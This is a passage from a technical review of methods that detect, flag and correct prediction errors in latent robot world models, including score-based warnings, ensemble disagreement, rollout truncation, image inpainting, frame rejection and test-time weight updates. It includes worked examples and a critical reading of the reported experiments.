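The left factor measures whether the predicted state is reachable, and the right one measures whether the action explains the change. MEND uses only the left factor. Alrasheed and colleagues tested the right one with a network that infers the action from two consecutive states, and its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions tend to fit the action.

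The small network learns from recorded transitions and never sees the world model's output:

1. Take a real pair of consecutive latent states, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$.
2. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ of size $\sigma$ to $z_{t+1}$.
3. Train the network $s$ to point from the noisy version back toward the real one, by minimising

$$\sigma^2\,\big\|\,s(z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon \mid z_t, \sigma) + \varepsilon/\sigma\,\big\|^2$$

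The output is an arrow that points toward more plausible next states and is longer the further away they are. Suppose the latent state were a single number, the pusher's position, and the real next position were always 3.0. The model predicts 3.4, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The arrow is then

$$s = \frac{3.0 - 3.4}{0.5^2} = -1.6$$

Its squared length is the warning signal. Multiplying it by $\sigma^2$ gives a correction of $-0.4$, which moves the prediction back to 3.0.

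DINO-WM's latent state covers 196 image patches, and the arrow has a separate part for each. Long parts mark the patches that look wrong, so one pass through the network gives both the warning and the location of the suspect patches. The network has 10.3 million parameters, was trained on about 500 trajectories, and takes roughly half as long to run as DINO-WM's predictor. Alrasheed and colleagues also standardise the warning against its usual value on accurate predictions. The method needs no hand labelling, but this step requires some recordings of real outcomes.

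The tests of MEND used published DINO-WM models for two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. A prediction counted as wrong if its error was above the median, so half were wrong by definition.

| Task | Detection AUROC, MEND | Detection AUROC, single bell curve | Finding the wrong patches, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PointMaze | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The middle column is a simple baseline that fits one bell curve to valid states. The last column measures how well the arrow ranks the wrong patches above the others (the area under a precision-recall curve), where random ranking would score 0.50. The maze agent fills only a small part of the image and the error is concentrated there, so a bad prediction is harder to detect but easier to locate. The most suspicious fifth of the patches held about a third of the total error after a single step and more than 80% deep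 into a rollout.

### Correcting the prediction

MEND can also edit the predicted latent state before the predictor uses it again. It follows the arrow in up to ten small steps, each covering 30% of the suggested distance, with a weak pull back toward the original prediction. It then keeps the version with the lowest warning. Editing needs a much smaller noise size than detection (0.05 instead of 0.39), and values above 0.08 made predictions worse. Alrasheed and colleagues first planned to edit only the suspicious patches, but the arrow is so short elsewhere that this restriction was unnecessary.

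A single correction reduced the latent error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze, and it improved almost every prediction. In a rollout, the correction has to be applied at every step, because the benefit of correcting only the first step soon disappears. The table shows the error per patch on Wall.

| Rollout step | Uncorrected | Corrected at every step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.770 | 1.626 | 8% |
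| 5 | 2.370 | 2.237 | 6% |
| 9 | 2.830 | 2.732 | 3% |

The researchers describe the reduction as roughly constant with depth, but in this table it shrinks in both percentage and absolute terms. The corrected error at step 9 is larger than the uncorrected error at step 5. An agent that can take a new image four steps earlier would benefit more from doing so than from the correction.

The gains are small because many wrong predictions are still plausible. If the pusher could end up anywhere between 2 and 4, a prediction of 3.4 looks plausible even when the truth is 3.0, so the arrow has almost no length. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the correction as a feasibility result, and they haven't tested whether it helps a planner.

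The same limit probably makes MEND a poor detector of changed physics. If a block is heavier than in training, the model predicts that it slides as far as a light block would. That movement was normal in the recordings MEND learned from, so the prediction looks plausible. MEND should do better on predictions that break the rules of the familiar scene, such as an agent jumping across a wall. Both tests used familiar environments, so it is unknown how MEND behaves when an object's appearance changes, for example to a red block that was in neither MEND's training data nor the world model's.

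### What a detection score of 0.80 is worth

An AUROC of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the warnings are right. Suppose that 10% of predictions are bad, and that a threshold catches 60% of them while also flagging 20% of the good ones. A detector with a score near 0.80 can do about this well. Out of 1,000 predictions:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 60 of them.
- 900 are good, and the detector flags 180 of them.

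The detector flags 240 of the 1,000 predictions, and only 60 of those (25%) are bad. Of the 760 it lets through, 40 (about 5%) are bad. A warning therefore raises the chance that a prediction is bad from 10% to 25%, and no warning lowers it to about 5%.

At a fixed threshold, a larger share of warnings are right when bad predictions are more common. If 1% of predictions are bad, only about 3% of warnings are right. If half are bad, as might happen in a very unfamiliar scene, 75% are right, provided the detector still works there. A threshold tuned in a familiar setting can therefore seem useless there, because nearly all its warnings are false, and still be useful in a new one.

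Planning makes prediction errors harder to detect, since a search over thousands of predicted futures tends to find those that look good only because of an error the detector misses. The detector therefore probably catches a smaller share of errors in the plans a planner chooses than in the ordinary predictions used to measure its detection rate.

### Disagreement between predictors, and the next camera image

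Another common signal comes from an ensemble, which is a set of predictors that learn the same task from different starting weights. They tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to differ where the data are sparse. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train a set of $K$ small predictors on the latent states of a frozen world model. Each outputs a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state, and the signal is

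$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ (an entropy) measures how spread out a distribution is. If every predictor gives the same broad distribution because the outcome is truly random, the two terms cancel. The signal rises only when the predictors contradict each other.

The threshold comes from recordings that the predictors did not train on. Each recording contributes the signal value that only a small, chosen share of its steps exceeds, and the threshold is set near the top of these values. With 100 recordings and a 5% tolerance, it is the 96th smallest. A new recording from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of triggering warnings on no more than the chosen share of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar scenes, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch an unfamiliar one.

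In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues also tested a signal based only on the predicted latent state. It separated safe from unsafe situations with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 92% when the signal also used the action and 94% for the ensemble. In one rollout, the car entered a region absent from the model's training data, and the model predicted that it was back somewhere safe. The predicted state looked normal, so the error was visible only in the strange jump from the current state. MEND also evaluates this jump, because its network takes both the current and predicted states as input.

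Disagreement has a serious weakness, because predictors that learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed there and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. What did rise sharply was the difference between the model's last prediction and the encoding of the next camera image:

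$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$$

Cao and Bansal turn this error into a safety margin. At each step they draw a ball around the next predicted latent state, with a radius large enough to cover a share $1 - \alpha_t$ of the errors so far, up to a fixed limit. The share adapts as the robot moves:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the ball and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the next ball, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four hits cancel the effect of one miss on $\alpha_t$, so before the fixed limit applies, the error falls outside the ball about 20% of the time in the long run. The system then searches the ball for the least safe state and acts on that instead of the prediction.

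Of the signals covered here, this one is the best for detecting a heavier block or a stickier canvas, because it compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. But the robot has to make at least one push with the wrong physics before the signal can detect the change, and that push may knock something over. Like the one-step diagnostic test, this signal also misses an encoder that misreads every image in the same way.

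### Observing and replanning sooner

Since most warnings may be false alarms, the first response should only take extra time, as taking a new image and planning again does. A LeWorldModel planner that normally executes all five chunks of a plan could execute only one after a warning and then replan.

How much time frequent replanning takes depends on the model. At the 53 seconds per plan that Zhou and colleagues measured for DINO-WM, planning five times instead of once would take more than four minutes, while LeWorldModel is far faster. Replanning doesn't correct a faulty encoder or wrong physics, but it limits how long the robot acts on each mistake. An agent that replans more often should also score the predicted state at the end of the part of the plan it will execute, to avoid the repeated waiting that Vesessook and Yang described.

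Planning can outperform random actions even when the rollouts are poor. Hansen and Wang planned 32 steps ahead and replanned every 16. On the ten unseen tasks, before any fine-tuning on them, their planner reached a normalised score of 0.276, compared with 0.118 for random actions, even though the same model's rollouts there were more than 12 decibels worse than a still picture. The improvement is not entirely due to the world model, because the planner started its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the training data.

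### Shortening the rollout

If predictions go wrong after a certain depth, the planner can stop there. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use such a rule, but during training. Their model predicts the state of a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, as 45 numbers. It doesn't use images. Five small output networks share one recurrent network, and the uncertainty at step $i$ is the variance of their five predictions:

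$$u_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\mu_{k,i} - \bar\mu_i)^2$$

Each training rollout runs for at least four steps, then stops when the average uncertainty reaches a threshold $T$ or at step 32, whichever comes first. The threshold is the typical uncertainty of predictions two steps ahead, measured at the end of a short warm-up, and was 0.081 for this robot. As the model improves, its uncertainty falls and the rollouts get longer.

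The researchers compared this with training on a fixed 8 or 32 steps. The errors below are in normalised units, where always predicting the average state would give an error of about 1.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Fixed, 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

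The last column gives the steps needed to match the accuracy of the fixed 32-step model. Adaptive training needed 72% fewer. In a rendered example, the 8-step and adaptive models both followed the real robot closely for 32 steps. By step 96, the pose predicted by the 8-step model had collapsed, while the adaptive model's pose stayed coherent to step 160, with joint angles off by about 0.08 radians (5 degrees). The average difference is less dramatic, with the adaptive model's error over 160 steps only 15% lower.

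In a control experiment, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and trained a new model on the same schedule without measuring uncertainty. The new model was just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. The uncertainty signal was only a convenient way to find the schedule. The researchers say the threshold shapes training and does not guarantee that rollouts are reliable at deployment, so the result doesn't show that cutting rollouts at run time helps a frozen model.

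A planner could still use the rule, but it would have to cut all candidate plans at the same step. Otherwise it would compare one plan's outcome after two steps with another's after five. A softer option is to add a penalty to the cost, $C + \lambda u$, so that the planner avoids plans with uncertain outcomes. Zymla and colleagues tried something similar when they trained a policy inside their model. A larger penalty lowered the imagined reward but also narrowed the gap between it and the reward in simulation.

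Short rollouts can miss the benefit of actions that only help later. If the pusher is on the wrong side of the T-shaped block, it first has to go around, which brings the block no closer to the goal. A planner that predicts only one chunk ahead may score going around no higher than staying put. Where replanning is fast enough, it seems better to keep the long rollout and execute fewer of the planned actions each time.

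### Falling back to a safe action

When a mistake would be hard to undo, the robot can hand control to a cautious policy. Both safety systems above estimate how far the next predicted state is from failure and override the normal policy when the estimate falls below a threshold. Seo and colleagues also count states with high ensemble disagreement as failures. They tested this from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

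| Safety system | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also avoids ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Also avoids any high variance, including random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

With the oversensitive signal in the last row, the arm fails slightly less often than with the disagreement signal, but it leaves more than a quarter of the episodes unfinished.

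Cao and Bansal saw the same problem with a simulated arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disrupted the timing between the model and the camera, the disagreement-based system had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Their own system, which relies on observed error, finished the task most often. On a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, they replayed throws that had originally missed. When the camera images arrived late, their system made twice as many of these throws succeed as the best alternative did. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. The method assumes that a safe action exists, such as pulling the arm back.

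### Using predictions only to rank actions

A robot can also ask less of the model. Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMSTEER*, don't let a planner search freely for actions. They take a frozen policy, π0, which maps images and a written instruction to robot movements, and use a frozen world model to choose among its suggestions:

1. The policy proposes five action sequences of ten steps each.
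2. The system adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper.
3. The world model, which predicts DINOv2 features, rolls out all 13 candidates and decodes them into images.
4. A second frozen network scores how much progress each imagined video makes toward the instruction.
5. The robot starts on the best-scoring candidate and repeats the process after five steps.

When the world model ranks action sequences proposed by a policy, it only has to put them in the right order, so an error that affects all the candidates equally does no harm. Most candidates also stay close to what the policy learned from demonstrations, which leaves less room to exploit the model's mistakes than a search over thousands of random sequences does.

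Cui and colleagues compared the progress scores of real video clips with those of the model's imagined versions. At a horizon of ten steps, the correlation was moderate, at 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). It may overstate how well the system ranks candidates, because the test seems to compare different clips, some of which are easy to tell apart. The robot has to choose between continuations of the same moment, which probably differ much less.

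The robot tests are better evidence. They took place in a new laboratory, with a different robot, cameras, lighting and objects, and none of the networks had been trained on data from that laboratory. Each row covers 80 attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and place it in a container.

| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 19 | 23.75% |
| Policy's five proposals, ranked | 34 | 42.5% |
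| Proposals and simple movements, ranked | 53 | 66.25% |
| Proposals and simple movements, chosen at random | 0 | 0% |
| Simple movements only, ranked | 0 | 0% |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in whether the model ranks several proposals or executes one. The random choice is a weak baseline because eight of its 13 options are simple movements that can't complete the task. In a separate test, the robot reached for the object named in the instruction in 45 of 80 attempts, compared with 31 for the policy alone. The confidence intervals for this test overlap, and for one of the four objects the improvement was a single attempt.

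The need to rank imagined outcomes also limits how short the horizon can be. With a horizon of one step, the imagined images were too similar to rank reliably, so a shorter rollout can lead to a worse choice even though each prediction is more accurate. Some errors remained at ten steps because different outcomes looked alike from the single camera view.

The method is also slow, taking about 13 seconds per decision, or one second per candidate, though the candidates could run in parallel. The system always executes its top-ranked candidate, even when all 13 are bad. A warning signal could make the robot stop when even the best candidate looks unreliable, but Cui and colleagues did not test one.

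## Editing the input image before predicting

If a camera image contains something that the training recordings lacked, software can paint it out or recolour it before passing the image to the encoder, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This lowers the starting error $e_0$ in the error recursion before the predictor can enlarge it.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, developed a method of this kind, ReOI, for a robot arm that moves a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. A policy proposes several action plans, and DINO-WM predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, uses the predicted images to pick the best plan. If someone leaves a pressure cooker between the board and the pan, the cooker may fade out of the predicted images because DINO-WM's training data contained no such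 object. A plan that would hit the cooker then looks safe.

ReOI adds these steps:

1. Roll out a "safety-check" plan of a familiar kind from the unedited image. Because the actions are ordinary, an object that warps or vanishes is probably unfamiliar.
2. Divide the first frame into numbered regions. Show them to GPT-4o, together with the first and fifth frames of the rollout, and ask which regions have disappeared. Chen and colleagues chose the fifth frame because the decay usually shows within four steps.
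3. Cut out the flagged objects with a segmentation network and fill the holes with an inpainting network, which invents plausible background.
4. Roll out every candidate plan from the edited image.
5. Split each predicted frame into layers (robot, pepper, background) and estimate how far each is from the camera. Add the cut-out object at its original place and draw the layers from back to front, so that a gripper in front of the cooker covers it.
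6. Show the vision-language model four frames per plan. It rejects plans with collisions and picks the best of the rest, or asks for human help if none is safe.

The method doesn't need the training data to find the unfamiliar objects, because the model's own prediction errors point to them.

### Why unfamiliar objects vanish

Chen and colleagues attribute the decay to compounding error. The predictor favours visual features that were consistent and predictable in training, and it has learned no dynamics for a cardboard box, so its first prediction of the box is already slightly wrong.

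Suppose the predictor keeps 70% of the difference between a box patch and bare table at each step (an invented figure). After four steps 24% is left, and the decoder draws something close to table. Predictor A in the earlier two-number example removed the difference in one step by setting the unfamiliar number to zero. Shrinking unfamiliar differences stabilises a rollout, but here it also removes a real obstacle from the prediction. *ST-WAM* (2026) describes a similar tendency in models that predict video and robot actions together. When the current image looks different from the training images, the predicted future contains content from the training scenes instead of the real one.

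The decay also affects familiar objects. DINO-WM's predictor computes each patch's next value from all the patches in the recent frames, which lets it represent interactions such as a gripper lifting a pepper. The box patches also influence the prediction for the pepper, because no training example taught the predictor to ignore them. The DINOv2 encoder mixes information between patches too, so the box can change the pepper's encoding even in the first, real frame. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, DINO-WM predicted that a failed grasp would succeed, and in another the pepper disappeared from its prediction. Painting out the box removes its influence before the first step, whereas MEND corrects the latent state only after the box has affected a prediction.

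### The toy-kitchen experiment

The robot was a six-jointed industrial arm in a toy kitchen. Chen and colleagues trained the policy on 120 demonstrations and DINO-WM on 500 trajectories, 200 from the policy and 300 from random exploration. The training scenes varied in the positions of the cutting board and a spoon and in the orientation of the stove. For the tests, the researchers added objects such as a parcel box, a kettle and a pressure cooker.

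They also fine-tuned the decoder on 80 trajectories from the test environment, which included unfamiliar objects, while the predictor stayed frozen. This probably makes the detection step more reliable, since a decoder without such training might draw the box wrongly from the first frame. But the experiment therefore used new recordings and a short training run. Hansen and Wang needed only about 50 new trajectories per task to fine-tune their whole model, so a user who can collect 80 may be able to do that instead.

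The researchers compared the predicted images with what the camera later recorded. Higher is better for SSIM and lower is better for LPIPS.

| Measure | DINO-WM alone | With ReOI |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, whole frame | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| SSIM, familiar parts | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| LPIPS, whole frame | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| LPIPS, familiar parts | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The whole-frame scores overstate how much ReOI improves the world model's predictions. ReOI copies the box from the current camera image into every predicted frame. Because the box doesn't move, the true future frames contain almost the same pixels, so that part of the image matches regardless of what the world model predicted. When Chen and colleagues painted the unfamiliar objects out of both the predicted and the true frames and scored them again, the gain in SSIM shrank from 0.43 to 0.16.

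The second comparison is fairer, but the inpainting network may fill the same hole differently in the predicted and true frames, and the score counts that difference as a prediction error. The pepper covers only a small part of the image, so neither score reliably shows whether it ends up in the pan.

The planning results are more useful, but they rest on only ten trials per method.

| Method | Successes | Collisions |
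|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| TrustRegion | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ReOI | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The paper bases its claim of an "up to 3×" improvement on the rise from 2 to 7 successes. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison also has no run without the unfamiliar objects, so it's unclear how much of the lost performance ReOI recovered.

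TrustRegion refuses to use predictions for inputs too far from the training data. It bounds the prediction error by

$$\epsilon = L_T\,b_T + e_T$$

where $e_T$ is the largest error on the training data, $b_T$ measures the gaps between training points, and $L_T$ limits how quickly the error can change between them. Its complete lack of successes illustrates the cost of only detecting unfamiliarity: if every scene contains an unfamiliar object, a strict detector leaves the robot with almost nothing to do. The bound may not have been very protective either. Chen and colleagues found that predictions were usually good when the error was below 750, but the final region allowed errors up to 1,160.

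### Limits of painting objects out

**Moving objects.** ReOI puts each object back where it was in the current image, so it works only for objects that stay still. A hand reaching across the table would appear frozen in every predicted future. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) handles up to eight moving look-alike objects, but it trains an encoder on matched pairs of cluttered and clean images.

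**Contact.** The model predicts as if the painted-out object were absent, so a gripper can pass through the reinserted box. Chen and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the system should reject any plan that touches the box. That is true when the box is an obstacle, but not when the robot has to push it aside or pick it up. Contact is also difficult to detect from images, since a gripper passing behind a box can look much like one hitting it, and a brief collision can fall between the four frames that the vision-language model receives.

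**Errors in the other models.** The edit needs a vision-language model, a segmentation network and an inpainting network, and putting the object back also requires depth estimates. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining image errors to segmentation and inpainting. Errors also arise when a model chooses the final plan. Given ReOI's predictions, GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unsafe or failed plans and chose correctly in 85% of trials, while Llama 4 rejected 82% and chose correctly in 64%.

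A more worrying weakness is that the detection step could flag the object the robot is supposed to pick up. It flags whatever vanishes, DINO-WM sometimes erases the pepper, and the prompt to GPT-4o doesn't exclude the target object. If GPT-4o flagged the pepper, ReOI would paint it out and put it back as a fixed object, so no plan would appear to move it. Excluding the objects named in the task instruction would be a simple safeguard.

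Painting out too much can also hurt. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, edited images for robot policies instead of world models. Their system blurs each irrelevant object in turn and paints it out only if blurring it changes the policy's planned movement by at least 2 millimetres. With a policy called Octo, this restored the 67% success rate of the uncluttered scene, but painting out every irrelevant object did not. The researchers suspect that Octo's training scenes contained clutter, so a clean table was unfamiliar. With a second policy, OpenVLA, the two approaches helped about equally. GPT-4o often missed pot lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining loss with OpenVLA.

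ReOI is similarly selective, because a familiar spoon should not vanish during the safety-check rollout and so should stay in the image. The blur test could also work for a world model. Blurring an object and checking whether the predicted movement of the pepper changes would find objects that distort the prediction without vanishing from it.

**Time.** Chen and colleagues don't report how long ReOI takes to make a decision. In Hancock and colleagues' similar system, the GPT-4o query took just under three seconds and the other steps about two. At 0.75 seconds per step, the kitchen robot would take nearly seven steps in those five seconds. ReOI probably needs longer, because it also processes the predicted frames of every plan. In a still scene, though, it could query GPT-4o once and reuse the answer, as Hancock and colleagues do.

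The method therefore suits a robot that compares a handful of proposals. The search described earlier for LeWorldModel produces 9,000 imagined futures per plan, and adding the box back to each one would take far too long. That search could start from the edited image with little extra computation, but it scores futures by latent distance, so it would need a separate collision check to account for the obstacle.

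### Rejecting bad camera frames

Sometimes the whole image is affected, as when glare turns a frame almost white, so there is nothing to cut out and no background to restore. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ignore such a frame and continue from its own prediction.

Their main tests use DreamerV3, a world model that trains a policy on its own rollouts and keeps a running memory of past frames. For each new image $x$, the model produces a reconstruction $\hat x$ without using that memory. The rejection score is the average difference per pixel:

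$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|x^{(i)} - \hat x^{(i)}\big|$$

The threshold is five standard deviations above the average score in the normal environment. If normal frames scored 0.020 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004 (invented numbers), the threshold would be 0.040. The rule then works as follows:

1. If the frame scores below the threshold, use it.
2. If not, clean it by reconstructing it with the memory included, and score the result.
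3. If the cleaned frame passes, use that. If it fails, discard the frame and use the latent state that the model predicted.

While the agent discards frames, it acts on a rollout, so errors compound again. If bad frames occur at random, a run of them lasts four steps on average when 75% of frames are bad, and eight when 87.5% are. When a usable frame arrives, the agent resets its memory to match it.

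The researchers tested the rule in CARLA, a driving simulator, with five kinds of corruption: random pixel noise, glare, shifts between the colour channels, random changes in brightness or contrast, and blocked regions. They varied the corruption's strength and the share of frames affected. On a four-lane driving task, the agent with frame rejection scored higher for every corruption they tested than the unmodified agent, a standard noise filter and a model trained to ignore irrelevant detail. For all the methods, corrupting more frames did more damage than corrupting each frame more heavily.

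They also tried two other ways of deciding which frames to reject. One is a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random pixel noise. The other is the model's "surprise", which measures how far the new image moves the latent state from its predicted value:

$$S = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory, $p$ is the model's distribution over latent states before it receives the image, and $q$ is the distribution afterwards. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. The table gives average driving scores with 75% of frames corrupted.

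| Rejection rule | Pixel noise | Blocked regions | Colour shift | Brightness | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 572 | 484 | −188 | −466 | −578 |
| Surprise | 242 | 276 | 106 | 72 | 100 |

The scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 130 to 630. Still, the classifier did well on the noise in its training data and on blocked regions but failed on the other three, while surprise gave positive scores on all five. If you can't predict how the camera will fail, a signal from the world model itself seems safer.

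When the physics changes, a rejection rule based on surprise can discard good images. If a block is heavier than in training, an accurate image of it will contradict the prediction. Cao and Bansal use a similar mismatch as evidence that the model is wrong, but the rejection rule would treat it as a camera error. The reconstruction score avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on the memory and measures only whether the frame looks normal.

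Frame rejection can also discard real information. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests a car that should pull over when it meets something unfamiliar, such as an accident or a blocked road. With no special response, the car failed every time. With an instruction to pull over, it failed 63% of the time, because the unfamiliar images corrupted the latent state the driving policy relies on. Adding frame rejection cut the failure rate to 7.7%, though one failure in 13 episodes would give that figure, so the sample may be small. The car pulls over more reliably because it ignores the images of the accident, which is reasonable if the predicted road ahead is clear. But if the unfamiliar object is in the car's path to the roadside, rejecting the frame hides it, whereas ReOI puts the obstacle back.

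A robot with several cameras can instead drop only the bad ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues compute the surprise for each sensor alone, mask the sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keep the combination with the lowest surprise. For seven sensors this takes at most 14 evaluations, compared with 128 for trying every combination, and performance was similar. However, the model has to train with randomly missing sensors first, so this version doesn't work on an ordinary frozen model. The tests always left at least one sensor intact.

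Frame rejection also improved Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video model, on a clip of a robot pouring liquid with 75% of the input corrupted, raising the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. That score covers sharpness, smoothness and consistency, so the increase is only weak evidence that the predicted pouring was physically correct. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) tests a related idea on real robots, with evidence that a world model can help the policy when something blocks the camera. But the policy and world model were trained together, so the method doesn't repair an existing model.

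### Which changes an image edit can reach

Editing the input image can work when the image looks unfamiliar but the physics is familiar. Some experimental evidence supports it in two such cases, when the scene contains unfamiliar objects that nobody needs to touch and when occasional frames are bad.

Editing the image may also help with unfamiliar colours. Hancock and colleagues repainted an unfamiliar background in random neutral colours until it no longer affected the policy's output, which raised Octo's success rate by about 25%. They also cite an earlier method that replaces an unfamiliar target object in the image with one from the training data. Neither test involved a world model, but Push-T would be an easy place to try the idea. LeWorldModel's success fell to 6% on new canvas colours, and the original canvas is white, so software could repaint the new canvas white. The goal picture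 would need the same edit.

Editing the image can correct for a tilted camera only in some scenes. On a flat canvas viewed from above, rotating the image back by a known angle should restore both the appearance and the direction of each push. In a kitchen, a tilt reveals some surfaces and hides others, which a simple rotation can't undo.

Replacing an unfamiliar shape with a familiar one is risky. If software repaints an L-shaped block as a T, the encoder receives a familiar image, but the predictor calculates contact with edges the real block doesn't have. The rollout looks more plausible but may be just as wrong.

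Editing the image can't correct for changed physics. A weight hidden in a box, for example, doesn't change how the box looks, so there is nothing to repaint. But the action is also an input, and correcting it can sometimes help. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) considers a miscalibrated axis or slipped joint that distorts every command the robot sends. It estimates the distortion by comparing the errors of a frozen LeWorldModel with the errors that each possible distortion would cause, then replans with commands that cancel it. This works because the object still responds to a given movement in the same way. A heavier block responds differently, so the prediction itself has to be corrected, either by updating the model's weights during use or by adding a small learned module beside the frozen model.

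Editing the image also cannot fix errors caused by unseen combinations of familiar objects. In Stack-T, the pusher, the block and the canvas all look as they did in training, and only their arrangement is rare. There is nothing foreign to remove, and moving the block to a more familiar position in the image would mislead the planner about its actual position.

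## Updating part of the model between actions

A robot can use the gap between a predicted latent state and the next camera image to correct the model before the next plan, as well as to raise a warning. This correction, called test-time adaptation, can address problems that an image edit can't, such as a new shape or changed friction, because the error used for the update includes the effect of the action.

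### The AdaJEPA loop

Wang and colleagues published AdaJEPA, a simple version of this idea, in June 2026. It runs inside model predictive control and repeats five steps until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of replanning steps:

1. Search for a plan of five action chunks with the current model.
2. Execute the first chunk.
3. Take a new image and store the old image, the action chunk and the new image as one transition. The buffer keeps the five most recent transitions.
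4. Predict every transition in the buffer one step ahead, compare each prediction with the encoding of the image that followed, and take one gradient step to reduce the error.
5. Plan again with the updated model.

Resetting the weights and the buffer after each episode keeps a bad update from doing harm beyond it. The loss is the one-step prediction error averaged over the buffer $\mathcal{B}$:

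$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(o_i,\,a_i,\,o_{i+1})\in\mathcal{B}}\big\|f(E(o_i),a_i) - \mathrm{sg}(E(o_{i+1}))\big\|^2$$

The base model was trained with this kind of loss, including the stop-gradient (sg), which holds the encoding of the new image fixed. When Wang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, planning success stayed about the same, probably because one small gradient step on a few layers can't do much damage.

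By default, AdaJEPA updates only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder, a small network that turns pooled image features into the latent state. It keeps the learning rates from the original training, 0.0005 for the predictor and 0.00001 for the encoder.

Neither the loss nor the one-step diagnostic test can detect an encoder that makes the same error on every image.

### A worked update

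Suppose the latent state is a single number, the position of a block, and the model predicts

$$z' = z + w\,a$$

with $w = 1$, so a push of size 1 should move the block by 1. On a stickier canvas the true value of $w$ is 0.6. The robot pushes with $a = 1$ and the block moves by 0.6. The squared error is $(w - 0.6)^2$ and its gradient is $2(w - 0.6)$, so with a step size of 0.25 the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.25 \cdot 2(w - 0.6) = w - 0.5\,(w - 0.6)$$

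Each update halves the remaining error in $w$. The table shows the effect on a rollout of five pushes of size 1, which actually move the block by 3.0.

| Updates so far | $w$ | Predicted movement over five pushes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

In the error recursion, $L$ is 1 here and the starting error is zero, so the five-step error comes entirely from $\varepsilon$. Three pushes reduce that error by a factor of eight.

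The step size has to suit the actions. If the robot pushes with $a = 2$, the gradient is four times as large, and the same step size moves $w$ from 1.0 to 0.2 and back indefinitely. Wang and colleagues saw milder overshooting. Five times the training learning rate worked very well with one gradient step but could overshoot with several. A fifth of the training rate was stable but needed more steps.

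A harder problem is that the model uses the same weights in more than one situation. Suppose $w$ also predicts how the pusher moves through open space, where the true value is still 1. After three updates on pushes, the model would be wrong by 0.35 on every free movement. A buffer with three free movements and two pushes would pull $w$ toward 0.84, which is wrong for both. A real network has enough weights to separate the two cases to some extent, but five transitions cover few situations, and the loss does not penalize changes to predictions in the others. Sandwich-Residuals instead freezes the trained model and learns small corrections around it.

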